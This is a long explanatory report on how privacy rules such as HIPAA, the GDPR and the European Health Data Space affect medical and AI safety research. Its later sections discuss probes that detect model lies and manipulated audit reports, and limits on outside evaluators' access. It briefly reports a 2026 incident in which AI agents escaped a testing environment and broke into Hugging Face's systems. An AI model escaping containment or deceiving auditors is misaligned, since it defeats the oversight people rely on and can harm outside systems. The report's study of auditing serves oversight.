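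Their 2011 paper examined the consequences for newborn babies, because doctors managing a difficult pregnancy need earlier records quickly. It covered 2,525 counties over 12 years. When 10 percent more of a county's births took place in hospitals with electronic records, 16 fewer babies per 100,000 died in their first 28 days, compared with an average of 521 deaths per 100,000. Deaths from prematurity and complications of pregnancy fell, but deaths from accidents and birth defects did not. Deaths also did not fall among babies whose mothers had received no prenatal care and so had no earlier records to look up.

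In a typical county, a law limiting disclosure was associated with about 5 percent less use of electronic records. Combined with the first estimate, this suggests roughly 8 more deaths per 100,000 births, or about 1.5 percent of the average, but the uncertainty is large. Using the state laws as instruments, the researchers estimated that 10 percent more births in hospitals with electronic records would prevent between 7 and 80 deaths per 100,000. When they used only the basic disclosure law, in counties with more than three hospitals, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

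These studies are about patient care, but they are relevant to research because anyone who studies thousands of existing charts would much prefer electronic ones. The studies are also the best evidence that a privacy law can reduce the sharing of health data among institutions that had good reason to share.

Privacy laws can also go with more sharing. Health information exchanges are networks that pass patients' electronic records between otherwise unconnected hospitals and clinics. In *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (2016), Idris Adjerid and colleagues compared states that subsidised the exchanges, states that regulated their privacy, and states that did both, using data for every half-year from 2004 to 2009. Their results, as Simmons (2016), in *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care*, sets them out, were:

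| State's approach | Effect on health information exchanges |
|---|---|
| Subsidies and a requirement for patients' consent | 11 percent net increase in the chance that an area had a working exchange |
| Subsidies without privacy rules | No measurable gain |
| Privacy rules without subsidies | Negative |

Exchanges in the first group also reported less trouble from patients' privacy concerns. The simplest explanation is that consent rules cost money but reassure people, so they help when someone else pays. But states were not randomly assigned to these approaches, and a state that passed both a subsidy and a consent rule may have been more determined to make its exchanges work.

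### The GDPR and medical research

Measuring the effect of the GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law, presents the same problem. The law has applied in every member state since May 2018, so a before-and-after count of medical studies has no unaffected European group for comparison, and less than two years later the pandemic transformed medical research everywhere. The best comparison would use the rules that individual countries have added. Ireland, for example, made explicit consent the normal requirement for health research, while the GDPR itself allows other legal grounds.

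*What GDPR and the Health Research Regulations (HRRs) mean for Ireland*, a legal analysis, compares the Irish rules with HIPAA. It judges explicit consent under the GDPR to be more burdensome than a HIPAA authorization, and finds that Irish researchers' experience closely resembles the American findings. Some of those findings come from 331 reports that the Association of American Medical Colleges began collecting on the day the HIPAA rule took effect. The analysis presents these findings as effects of the rule without mentioning how the association gathered the reports. It is reasonable evidence that Irish researchers have similar complaints, but it cannot show how many studies Ireland lost.

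Under the UK's Data Protection Act of 1998, Ward and colleagues (2007) had to ask family doctors to get permission from randomly chosen patients before the researchers could contact them. Only 16 percent of the patients agreed, and health care workers were overrepresented among those who took part. The study had no comparison group of patients approached directly, so it is unclear how much of the low participation came from the law and how much from relying on busy doctors to ask.

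### What research gains from privacy

A privacy rule that leaves researchers with fewer participants may also give them better data, if patients who trust the system see a doctor sooner and tell the doctor the truth. Miller (2024), in *Privacy of Digital Health Information*, reviews evidence that some people avoid HIV tests and genetic tests because they fear what employers or insurers would do with the results. Others pay for a genetic test privately or take a test outside a clinic to keep it off their record. Research on medical records cannot make up for this loss, because even a complete set of charts lacks what patients never told their doctors.

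A privacy rule can raise or lower the supply of data, depending on what it requires. Miller and Tucker (2018) used surveys of more than 80,000 Americans from 2000, 2005 and 2010 to study who took genetic tests for cancer risk. More people took the tests in states that gave them control over whether their results could be passed on. Fewer did in states that required a detailed warning about privacy risks, apparently in large part because fewer hospitals offered the tests. Laws against discrimination made no detectable difference. HIPAA has elements of both the control laws and the warning laws, since an authorization form gives patients control and also warns them.

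People's stated wish for privacy is not always a good guide to their interests either. Miller cites a study of clinics in Malawi, where electronic records helped staff trace HIV patients who had stopped coming, and fewer people died of AIDS. Patients who had asked not to be traced benefited most.

The evidence on trust is thin for HIPAA itself. The surveys asked researchers whether the public's trust had grown, and researchers are poorly placed to know. Ness's 11 percent and the heart associations' 22 percent are better evidence of what epidemiologists and cardiologists believed than of patients' trust.

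In England, people's distrust hindered researchers far more than the individual refusals did. In 2013 the government planned to make de-identified National Health Service (NHS) records available for wider use, including by private companies, unless patients opted out. The programme, called care.data, met so much opposition that the NHS postponed it in 2014 and closed it in 2016, after more than a million people had opted out. In 2021 the NHS announced a similar plan to collect records from family doctors. More than a million people opted out in one month, and the government put the plan on hold.

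A million people is about 2 percent of England's population. If they differed from everyone else by 10 percentage points on some outcome, leaving them out would shift a national estimate by only 0.2 points. Researchers could easily have tolerated an error that small, but they could not work around the loss of the whole programme. Neither plan failed because a privacy law forbade it.

Smaller studies suggest what people object to in the use of their records. In *Let's get the best quality research we can*, Hill, Turner and colleagues (2013) reviewed 27 papers on public attitudes and then held discussions with 19 British men aged 54 to 69. In the papers, many people were uneasy about companies profiting from their data, and people were less restrictive about anonymous data. The men were split on whether researchers should use records without asking. After a presentation on how requiring consent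 can bias a study, those who had been reluctant became more accepting. The researchers had invited about 320 men, so the 19 who came were probably more interested in research than most.

For *The acceptability of conducting data linkage research without obtaining consent*, Xafis (2015) interviewed 26 Australian parents from the same project as the trial in which only 21 percent of mothers opted in. Xafis deliberately included parents who had not agreed to let researchers link their child's records. Most of those interviewed thought researchers should be able to link health records without consent, provided a separate organisation did the linking and removed the names first. If these views are common, a low opt-in rate mainly reflects people not returning a form and is weak evidence that they objected.

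#### The dispute over the Institute of Medicine's report

The committee described the surveys' contents as "anecdotal" and no substitute for systematic data on researchers' experience. It nevertheless found that the rule impeded research, because the surveys agreed with one another and with the trials and the single-site studies. It recommended better guidance from HHS and protection from lawsuits for board members who acted in good faith. Ideally, it wanted HHS to replace the rule's approach to research with one based on security, accountability and transparency that would allow some research on records without each patient's consent.

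Mark Rothstein, who later co-wrote *Does Consent Bias Research?*, objected that the report "misses the mark" in the subtitle of his 2009 article *Improve Privacy in Research by Eliminating Informed Consent?* The disagreement is about the purpose of consent. If consent is meant to protect data, encryption and penalties for misuse may work better and keep the sample complete. But if people are entitled to decide what others do with their records, researchers still have to ask them, however secure the data is.

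Evidence on attitudes partly supports both sides. In the papers that Hill and colleagues reviewed, many people saw the value of unrestricted research but still thought researchers should always ask permission, out of respect for the individual. Better evidence about lost studies would not change those people's minds, though they would learn from it how much research is lost when researchers must always ask.

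### How well each claim is supported

The claims that people make about the rule range from well established to untested:

| Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Shown by experiment | Sending an authorization form with the other study papers cuts participation by about three in ten. |
| Shown at single sites | Recruitment fell sharply at several institutions after 2003, and at some it recovered at least partly when local policy changed. Hospitals and boards treated the same lawful study differently. |
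| Estimated from state laws | Limits on disclosure slowed the spread of electronic records. Consent rules combined with subsidies went with more exchange of records. |
| Reported by researchers | Studies took longer and cost more. About one in ten investigators dropped a study idea because they expected a refusal. |
| Unmeasured | How many studies the country lost, how much those studies would have discovered, and whether the rule made patients more willing to take part in research. |

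## Which changes brought the data back

Since 2003, researchers, hospitals and regulators have tried to recover lost data by rewriting forms, merging reviews and letting researchers use records without asking each patient. These changes address different causes of data loss. A clearer form can bring back people who were put off by the paperwork, but it doesn't help when a stroke patient is too ill to sign, a study is waiting four months for approval, or a hospital lawyer is worried about a penalty.

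### Shorter and clearer forms

The early authorization forms were hard to read. Breese and colleagues (2004), whose work the National Academies describe, collected templates from the 125 academic medical centres with the most federal research funding and from 31 independent review boards. The authorization added about 744 words, or two pages, to a consent form. The templates had a median reading level of first-year college, and all were above the eighth-grade level, although half of American adults read at that level or below. Breese's team suspected that many institutions wrote the form to protect themselves from lawsuits rather than to inform patients.

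Even the one-page form in Beebe's trial reduced responses by more than a quarter, which suggests that length and difficulty were not the whole problem. The form may also have changed who answered. The National Academies reported that the trial found no detectable bias, but *The HIPAA authorization form and effects on survey response rates, nonresponse bias* (2007) reports that people who answered with the form described their general health as better and were more often nonsmokers. Beebe's team thought these differences were too small to matter much.

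Other simple forms have also done poorly. Shen and colleagues (2006) made the authorization for a school obesity programme as plain as their review board allowed, and 21 percent of parents signed. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers thought that talking to parents might have helped more than rewriting the form again.

The three-page California form that Walling and colleagues had to use scored 42 percent on a standard test of how understandable a document is, where 70 percent is the minimum. After seeing the first results, the team left the form out of its second mailing. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences rewrote its template to just under a seventh-grade reading level, according to Paal (2021). Walling and colleagues recommended that template as a model, but in 2024 they still listed whether a readable authorization raises enrolment as a question for future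 trials.

The nearest evidence comes from trials of consent forms, and it is not encouraging. In an international HIV trial, 77 sites used a standard consent form and 77 a concise one. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* reports that participants understood the purpose of randomisation about equally well with either form (80.2 percent with the concise form and 82 percent with the standard one). Everyone in the comparison had already signed, so the trial could not show whether the concise form persuaded more people to join. *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* describes an online experiment with a hypothetical trial, in which clearer wording about costs and compensation for injury made no observable difference to people's willingness to enrol.

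Putting the consent form on a screen has had mixed results. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, a systematic review, found five studies that compared consent rates on a screen with rates on paper or in person. Electronic consent had higher rates in two studies and about the same rate in a third. In the fourth, a video version matched paper but an app did worse, and in the fifth, an in-person conversation enrolled more people. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,535 people to text alone or to text with a video of a physician, a video of a patient or an animation. Consent rates were similar in all four groups.

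Electronic consent does make it easy to ask many people. Two Boston hospitals emailed 184,387 patients about joining a biobank, a store of blood and tissue samples linked to medical records. *Implementation of Electronic Consent at a Biobank* reports that 7,078 patients consented online, and that 3.5 percent of those emailed did so. That many volunteers can be useful for laboratory research, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common a disease is, because 96 percent of the people asked are missing.

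Consent rates can also differ widely with the same software. In Sweden, researchers invited 2,244 patients and relatives by letter to register electronic consent for a study of rare diseases, and 18.6 percent did. *Implementing electronic informed consent in rare disease genomics* reports a rate of 94 percent among 303 people in a programme for undiagnosed diseases. These families probably had more to gain. As in the opt-in studies, consent rates seem to depend more on who is asked and how than on what they sign.

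### What the Institute of Medicine proposed in 2009

The Institute of Medicine's committee thought better forms would not be enough. Its first choice was for Congress to exempt health research from the Privacy Rule and create a new system covering every researcher, whoever funded the work.

Nass and colleagues proposed different rules for two kinds of research. Research that does something to people, such as a drug trial, would follow the Common Rule and still need informed consent, which exists mainly to protect participants from physical harm. Research that uses only records or stored samples poses no such danger, so the committee proposed to govern it through security, openness and ethical review. Institutions certified for their privacy practices could collect named records without consent for approved purposes, link them, and pass them to researchers with the direct identifiers removed.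 A researcher who needed names would apply to an ethics board, which would weigh the safeguards and possible harms against the public benefit, which HHS had dropped from the waiver criteria in 2002.

The model was Ontario's system, in which the privacy commissioner approves the practices of certain organisations, which may then receive identifiable records without consent. In a large registry, this would fix both low participation and bias, because nobody has to sign a consent form.

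If Congress did not act, the committee wanted HHS to revise the existing rule and its guidance. Congress did not create the new system, and HHS took up only part of the second list:

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Move research out of the Privacy Rule | Not adopted |
| Let patients authorize future research | Adopted in 2013 |
| Allow one form for a trial and for storing samples | Adopted in 2013 |
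| Simplify the waiver criteria or define their terms | Criteria unchanged |
| Stop requiring hospitals to list research disclosures | HHS proposed this in 2011 but never made it final |
| Protect board members from lawsuits over good-faith decisions | Not adopted |
| Ban the re-identification of records by law | No general federal ban |
| Require hospitals to tell patients about breaches | Congress required it in 2009 |

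HHS adopted the changes that made it easier to ask patients for permission, but not the proposals that would have helped researchers who could not ask patients, or boards that were afraid to approve requests.

### The 2013 changes to authorization

Before 2013, a patient joining a drug trial that also stored blood for later research had to sign two authorizations. A hospital may refuse the trial drug to someone who will not authorize the use of records for the trial, but not to someone who declines the storage. Arnold & Porter's *Revised HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2013), a law firm's analysis, explains that HHS wanted separate forms so that patients would see that the storage was optional. Researchers complained that the extra form hindered them and did not match the Common Rule. When HHS proposed to allow a single form, it acknowledged that several forms could confuse patients and had reportedly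 hampered recruitment.

The HIPAA amendments of 25 January 2013 changed the rules to let one form cover both activities if it separates them clearly and the patient actively agrees to the optional one. An opt-out box is not enough. Some researchers had less to gain, since 76 percent of investigators in the HMO network's survey had already merged a study's authorization into its consent form.

Allowing people to authorize future research mattered more for existing data. HHS had held that an authorization must describe a specific study, so a biobank could get permission to store a sample but not to use it in studies not yet designed. According to Nass and colleagues, researchers had to contact every donor again for each new project or ask a board for a waiver. Since 2013, donors have been able to authorize later studies in advance.

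This saves researchers from asking the same people twice and losing some of them the second time. It does not help when nobody asked the patients at all, as with the epidemiologist's 5,000 charts. HHS acted on complaints rather than trial results, so it is unknown how many participants the single form brought back.

### The revised Common Rule

The next reform, the revised Common Rule, reduced duplicate review. Most of it applied from January 2019. It exempts research on records that HIPAA already protects, so a hospital's own investigator studying its charts still needs a HIPAA authorization or waiver but no longer needs Common Rule approval as well.

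The exemption depends on where the researcher works. The blood-thinner epidemiologist works at a separate university that HIPAA does not cover, so the exemption does not apply, although researchers who record no identifiers can use a different one. The exemption also does not remove the HIPAA requirement, so it shortens the wait for some studies without changing which patients end up in them.

The revision also ended the old mismatch over finding participants. A board may now let researchers read records to identify eligible patients without first getting their informed consent. This would have helped in Pittsburgh, where recruitment rose when researchers could read maternity records, though the hospital would still have had to agree.

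### One board for many hospitals

Hospitals have always been allowed to rely on another institution's waiver, but few did. In AcademyHealth's survey, 28 percent of researchers who needed a waiver had to get one from every site, while 9 percent used the same waiver everywhere. Three percent had to give up a study because the sites could not agree.

Regulators eventually required much multi-site research to rely on a single review board. In January 2018, the National Institutes of Health introduced this requirement for most of the multi-site studies it funds. In January 2020, the revised Common Rule extended it to most federally funded multi-site research in the United States. The requirement does not apply to privately funded studies that fall outside the Common Rule.

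The best numbers come from an earlier voluntary scheme, the National Cancer Institute's central board for its large cancer trials. *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner et al., 2010) compared sites that used the board with sites that did not. Review at the sites that used it was 33.9 days faster and took 6.1 fewer hours of research staff time, which saved about $717 per initial review. But the board cost $161,000 a month to run, about $55,000 more than it saved. It would have needed roughly 225 initial reviews a month to break even.

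Sites had chosen whether to join, so some of the 34 days saved may be due to hospitals that were already quick or willing to trust outsiders. Wagner's team also could not tell whether the central board's reviews were better or worse, because there is no agreed measure of a good review. Even so, saving a month is considerable when Newgard's team waited a median of 118 days in Los Angeles.

Much local review remains. Under the cancer board's original arrangement, a local chair or small committee still had to decide whether to accept each central approval. Under the current rules, hospitals still check conflicts of interest, staff training, state law and their own capacity to do the study. Many also decide on the HIPAA waiver themselves, because the single-board requirement comes from the Common Rule, not HIPAA.

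The single review board addresses fear of liability, which most of the other reforms did not. The revised Common Rule lets regulators act directly against an outside board that breaks the rules, so a hospital relying on that board has less reason to fear punishment for the board's mistakes. Congress had given hospitals more reason to fear penalties in 2009, when it raised the yearly cap on HIPAA penalties from $25,000 to $1.5 million.

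### The argument over using records without consent

None of these changes gives researchers the charts of patients who never reply. Researchers can use those charts only if someone allows it without the patient's signature.

Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, make the ethical case for research on health records without consent. They argue that a patient's record exists whether or not the patient agrees to research, and that refusing consent does not make it safe, because most breaches happen in clinics and hospitals and researchers who work on the data remotely add little risk. Asking for consent can also ruin the research. When Hamburg began to require consent for its cancer registry, registrations fell by 70 percent and research on the registry stopped.

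Their moral premise is the "duty of easy rescue", which holds that someone who can save a drowning child and only get their clothes muddy ought to do it. They argue that people likewise ought to contribute their records when the risk to each is minimal and the benefit to others is large. They would therefore drop the consent requirement for minimal-risk studies of records. For riskier studies, they would drop it only if asking was impracticable, the benefit far outweighed the risk, the public knew about the research, and anyone harmed was compensated.

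Mark Rothstein, objecting to the Institute of Medicine's report in 2009, had already denied that research on records is low-risk. He argued that someone may re-identify the records, companies may exploit them, and findings may harm a whole ethnic group. Some people also object to certain research on religious or cultural grounds, and a patient who comes for treatment has not agreed to become a research subject. Rothstein pointed out that boards could already waive consent, and thought the committee should have fixed the waiver instead of proposing a certification scheme it barely described.

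The two sides disagree about whether a duty to give something allows others to take it without asking. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that if everyone could easily end a blood shortage by giving a few millilitres, everyone ought to. Many people would accept that and still object to a hospital taking their blood without asking. The objection is weaker for records, because the hospital already has them, but it still applies for someone who cares how the records are used.

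Rothstein's strongest evidence was a national survey that the committee itself had commissioned. It asked people which view of research on their records was closest to their own:

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Researchers may use my information without consent | 1% |
| No consent needed if my identity is never revealed and a review board supervises | 19% |
| General consent in advance is enough | 8% |
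| Ask me about each study | 38% |
| Do not contact me or use my information at all | 13% |
| Not sure | 20% |

Rothstein concluded that only 1 percent would approve of research without consent. The second answer is much closer to what the committee proposed, so the fairer figure is about 20 percent. That is still a minority, compared with the 59 percent who wanted to be asked or left alone. The most common reason for objecting to use without consent, at 77 percent, was that people would feel violated and betrayed by researchers. The groups most worried included ethnic minorities and people with stigmatising illnesses, whom research has often failed to represent.

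### Public notice and secure environments

The usual compromise is to notify the public and let people opt out, because most people do nothing and so stay in the data. England has had a national opt-out since 2018, and about 5 percent of patients have used it, which is too few to distort most national estimates by much.

Silence after a notice counts as permission only if people saw the notice. Before the failed care.data programme, the NHS sent a leaflet to households, but in a BBC poll fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it.

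Whether people accept such a scheme also depends on what happens to the data afterwards. In a secure research environment, the records stay on a computer system that the data holder or a trusted body controls. Staff there remove direct identifiers and can link records from several hospitals. The researcher logs in, runs the analysis and asks for the results. Staff release only the results, after checking that no table describes a group so small that someone could recognise a person in it.

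This suits the blood-thinner study well. The epidemiologist could use exact dates for all 5,000 patients and find those who bled and went to another hospital, without holding a file that a thief could steal. But under HIPAA, letting an outsider view identifiable records remotely is a disclosure, so the epidemiologist would still need a waiver, or a data use agreement for a limited data set.

England is the clearest case of such a system restoring access. OpenSAFELY, which Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford and its partners built in 2020, lets researchers write their analysis on made-up data and then send the program to run where family doctors' records are already stored. A public log shows every program that has run. Its first large study, by Williamson and colleagues (2020), covered more than 17 million adults and 10,926 deaths related to Covid-19. The NHS had abandoned care.data only four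 years earlier. The pandemic helped, because the government used emergency powers to allow the work and the public had an obvious reason to want the results.

Secure environments can also add cost and delay. When the agency that runs Medicare announced in 2024 that researchers would have to work inside its own system instead of receiving files, many objected that the fees would shut out students and small projects.

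### The European Health Data Space

The European Union is about to combine these remedies on a much larger scale. Its European Health Data Space regulation, in force since 26 March 2025, covers patients' access to their own records and "secondary use" of health data, which includes research, public statistics, and developing and testing algorithms.

A researcher will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. The body normally has three months to decide and can take three more. If it agrees, hospitals and other holders must supply the data, normally within three months. The data exclude names and other direct identifiers. The researcher analyses them in a secure environment and may take away only anonymous results. Insurers may not use the data to set premiums, and nobody may use them for advertising.

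The duty to supply data is the largest departure from HIPAA. An American hospital faces no penalty for turning down a researcher with a valid waiver, whereas a European hospital can be fined for withholding data from the access body. This directly addresses institutional over-caution, because refusing now carries a risk too.

Patients may opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and may later reverse that choice. A country can pass a law that lets public bodies use opted-out patients' records for important purposes, such as addressing a serious threat to health, if they cannot get the data another way. Countries may also set stricter conditions for genetic data. A study across several countries could therefore still have to meet several sets of rules.

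Most of the secondary-use provisions apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genetic and some other data from March 2031, so there are no results to judge yet. Access may also be slow, since researchers in Finland, which has run a similar permit system since 2020, have complained of long waits and high fees. Opt-out rates will matter too, because a country where 3 percent of people refuse will have very different data from one where 30 percent do, even under the same law.

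## Which AI safety research depends on personal data

A privacy rule can hold back only research that uses information about people. Medical research nearly always needs this information because it studies patients. Some AI safety research also needs real people's records or conversations, but much of it needs only a model and questions the researchers wrote.

Research on a single kind of AI risk may or may not need personal data, depending on the question. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors of AI companies check four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. In the case of misuse, testers can learn whether a model could help with a cyberattack by asking it to break into a practice computer, but finding out who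 is using it for cyberattacks requires looking at customers' accounts.

Tests for dangerous capabilities mostly give the model written tasks and grade what it does. Some also recruit volunteers, who can consent when they sign up, to see whether a model helps beginners do something dangerous. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, uses the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Those numbers describe the model, and researchers can make up the text. To study deception, researchers put a model in a staged situation where it has a reason or an instruction to lie, and compare its answer with the one it gives elsewhere.

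Other research studies data about people directly. A fairness audit tests whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people, so the auditor needs information about the people in each group. Researchers who study harm to users need to see what users and chatbots wrote to each other, or how the users fared afterwards. Tests of whether a model reveals its training data need personal data only in some cases. A researcher can look for passages from published books, or train a small model on invented records and try to extract them, but finding out whether a commercial model reveals real people's addresses means handling real addresses.

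| Research | What it mainly uses | Data about real people | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Written tasks | Rarely | Access to the model before release, and time |
| Interpretability | Model internals | Rarely | Access to internals |
| Deception | Staged prompts, model internals | Rarely | Access to internals |
| Leaks of training data | Model outputs, known training texts | Sometimes | Access to the training data |
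| Fairness audits | Realistic cases with each person's group | Usually | Limits on sensitive data |
| Harm to users | Conversations, surveys, health outcomes | Yes | Company control of conversations, privacy rules |
| Detection of misuse | Accounts and conversations | Yes | Company control of conversations, privacy rules |
| Medical AI | Patient records | Yes | HIPAA, hospital policy, cost |

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments of the leading models focused on their capabilities and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception. Most of that testing therefore needed little or no personal data.

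### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what limits an audit while varying at once how far the auditor can see into the model, how many queries the auditor can send it, and how much computing power the auditor has. They use "data" to mean the number of queries, not records about people.

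Goyal and colleagues' auditor is a small neural network, called a probe, trained on examples where the right answer is known. They measure computing power by the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the probe. Model access increases in steps. At the lowest level, the probe receives only the model's output. At the next, it also receives the score or probabilities behind the output. Further levels add the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination of the three resources 64 times.

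They tried this on three tasks. In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approved 70 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other, the gap would be 10 percentage points. In the manipulation task, a developer under audit sometimes reported the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect these false reports. In the third task, the probe predicted whether a language model's reply was a lie.

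The score for the fairness task was the average error in the estimated gap. The score for the other two tasks was AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
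| More queries | Error falls by 4 to 10 points with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Larger probe | Error falls by 2 to 10 points | Rarely helps | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |
| More model access | Error falls by 1 to 3 points | AUROC rises by about 0.19 in all | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, 0.01 or less with each further one |

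Access to hidden layers adds little to the fairness audit because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The auditor mainly needs enough outputs. If an auditor without a trained probe sends 50 queries for each group and subtracts one approval rate from the other, the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way when about half the answers are approvals. Cutting that to 2 points takes about 9,600 queries in total. The probes needed far fewer because they had been trained on 1,155 other models with known gaps, which an auditor of a real lender would not have.

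With access only to yes-or-no predictions, the probe detected manipulation no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50), however many queries it made, since a plausible answer to the wrong input looks like any other answer. Access to the hidden layer nearest the input helped, probably because that layer retains details of the input that later layers discard. Even with access to every layer, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, so the probe would still rank nearly a third of pairs of manipulated and unmanipulated cases in the wrong order.

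The lies came from a public dataset in which the model had to say whether a statement was true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so adding a layer helped more than having thirty times as many transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.98. Results varied a good deal across the four models. From the text of the reply alone, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma.

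These scores fell sharply on kinds of lies the probes had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model changes its usual answer because the topic is harmful, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training transcripts usually made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. Access to a model's internals therefore helps detect lies, but not yet reliably enough for an auditor.

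The fairness result bears most on privacy, but it is also the furthest from practice. Goyal and colleagues trained tiny classifiers, each with five inputs, on 5,000 artificial cases. The auditor knew the group for every query, and the queries came from the same artificial population used to calculate the true gap. An auditor of a real lender needs information about real applicants in each group. If the applicants in the sample are unlike the rest, more queries will only make the wrong answer more precise, as a larger sample would have done in the Canadian stroke registry. The study shows that fairness audits need many queries, but it leaves out the harder problem of obtaining realistic cases that record each person's group, which several laws restrict.

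Some of the study's charts show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, which makes every resource look a little more effective than it would be for an auditor with one attempt. But a better probe design might do more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also caution that three tasks cannot represent all audits.

### Trade secrets as the obstacle to work on deception

None of the three tasks used real people's records. A waiver of authorization would not help a researcher who studies deception, because the researcher needs access to the model's internals, which only the company can grant. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators could only send queries and read the answers, often with the same access as any customer.

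*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives companies' reasons for limiting outside evaluators' access to their models. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out details of its design, such as the size of its hidden layers. An evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and someone with access to the safety filters could leak ways to bypass them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. The testing periods are short, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

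If the results on lies hold more widely, a company could compromise by showing evaluators only the hidden layer nearest the output, which provided nearly all of the gain. Mistral's model was an exception, since deeper layers kept adding to the gain. Sharing even one layer would also reveal its size, which is one of the details that companies keep secret.

The investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face breach shows how narrow outside access can be after a serious incident. Agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue seven questions agreed beforehand, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They also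 could not query the main model involved, but METR, the evaluation group that did the work, says OpenAI had closed that model to its own researchers too.

Neither the seven questions nor the six days resulted from a privacy law. If anything, the investigators had too little legal backing. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but the breach did not meet the law's definition, which centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

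Companies have since promised outside evaluators more independence and are negotiating the terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar commitment days later. But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies had sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work. Another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk, which leads to arguments and deletions.

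Privacy is one issue in these disputes, because a model can reveal personal information from its training data and a company's logs contain its customers' conversations. Goyal and colleagues list privacy, along with trade secrets, among the reasons firms resist access. But withholding a hidden layer's activations on an invented prompt cannot protect anyone's privacy.

The company's incentives are much like those of a hospital that turns down a researcher with a valid waiver. A leak would harm the company, while most of the benefit of a good audit goes to other people. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run their analyses through a controlled interface without holding the model, much as researchers use health records in a secure environment. They think such safeguards would probably manage the risks, though some of the tools are still slow and awkward, and one kind needs every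 party to be online at once.

### Testing medical AI on patient records

Medical AI is the part of the field where HIPAA applies directly. Suppose a company has a model that predicts which patients on a blood thinner will have serious bleeding within thirty days. Testers usually try it on past records. They give the model each patient's chart only up to the day the patient left hospital, then check its predictions against which patients bled. A hospital may then run the model on current patients without showing doctors its output. The most demanding test is a trial that compares patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors do not.

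A hospital doesn't need anyone's permission to check a tool on patient charts for its own use, but researchers who want to publish a general finding from the same charts have to use one of the methods HIPAA allows. An outside company may process the charts for the hospital under a contract that requires it to protect them.

The test needs many charts because bleeding is uncommon. If 4 percent of the 5,000 patients bled, there would be 200 cases, and a minority group that made up 5 percent of the patients would have about ten of them. If the model caught eight of those ten, its true detection rate for the group could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, so the test could hardly show whether the model works as well for that group as for others. A consent requirement would make the estimate even less reliable by reducing the number of charts, particularly if the patients who bled are the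 ones who do not reply.

Many researchers avoid the problem by using public collections of de-identified records. One of the best known, MIMIC-IV, comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its creators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount but kept the intervals between them, so a tester could still count thirty days from discharge. But the records come from only one hospital, so a patient who bled and went elsewhere would be wrongly counted as a success. Users must take a training course and sign an agreement not to share the data. That agreement, rather than HIPAA, limits their freedom to send the records to a company's chatbot.

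*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) points out that a hospital that cannot send patient data outside must run open models, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The hospital can then inspect those models in ways that outsiders can't inspect commercial ones. However, most of the evidence about how well AI does in medicine comes from large commercial models that hospitals reach over the internet. At least in the United States, keeping the data in-house is often the hospital's own decision, because the Privacy Rule allows the contract described above.

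Other tests use no patient records. The same study tested four open models on 2,595 questions from twelve years of Spain's entrance exam for specialist doctors. Exam questions raise no privacy problems, but a hospital cannot tell from a good score how a model will handle a long, untidy chart.

#### Which patients and places are missing

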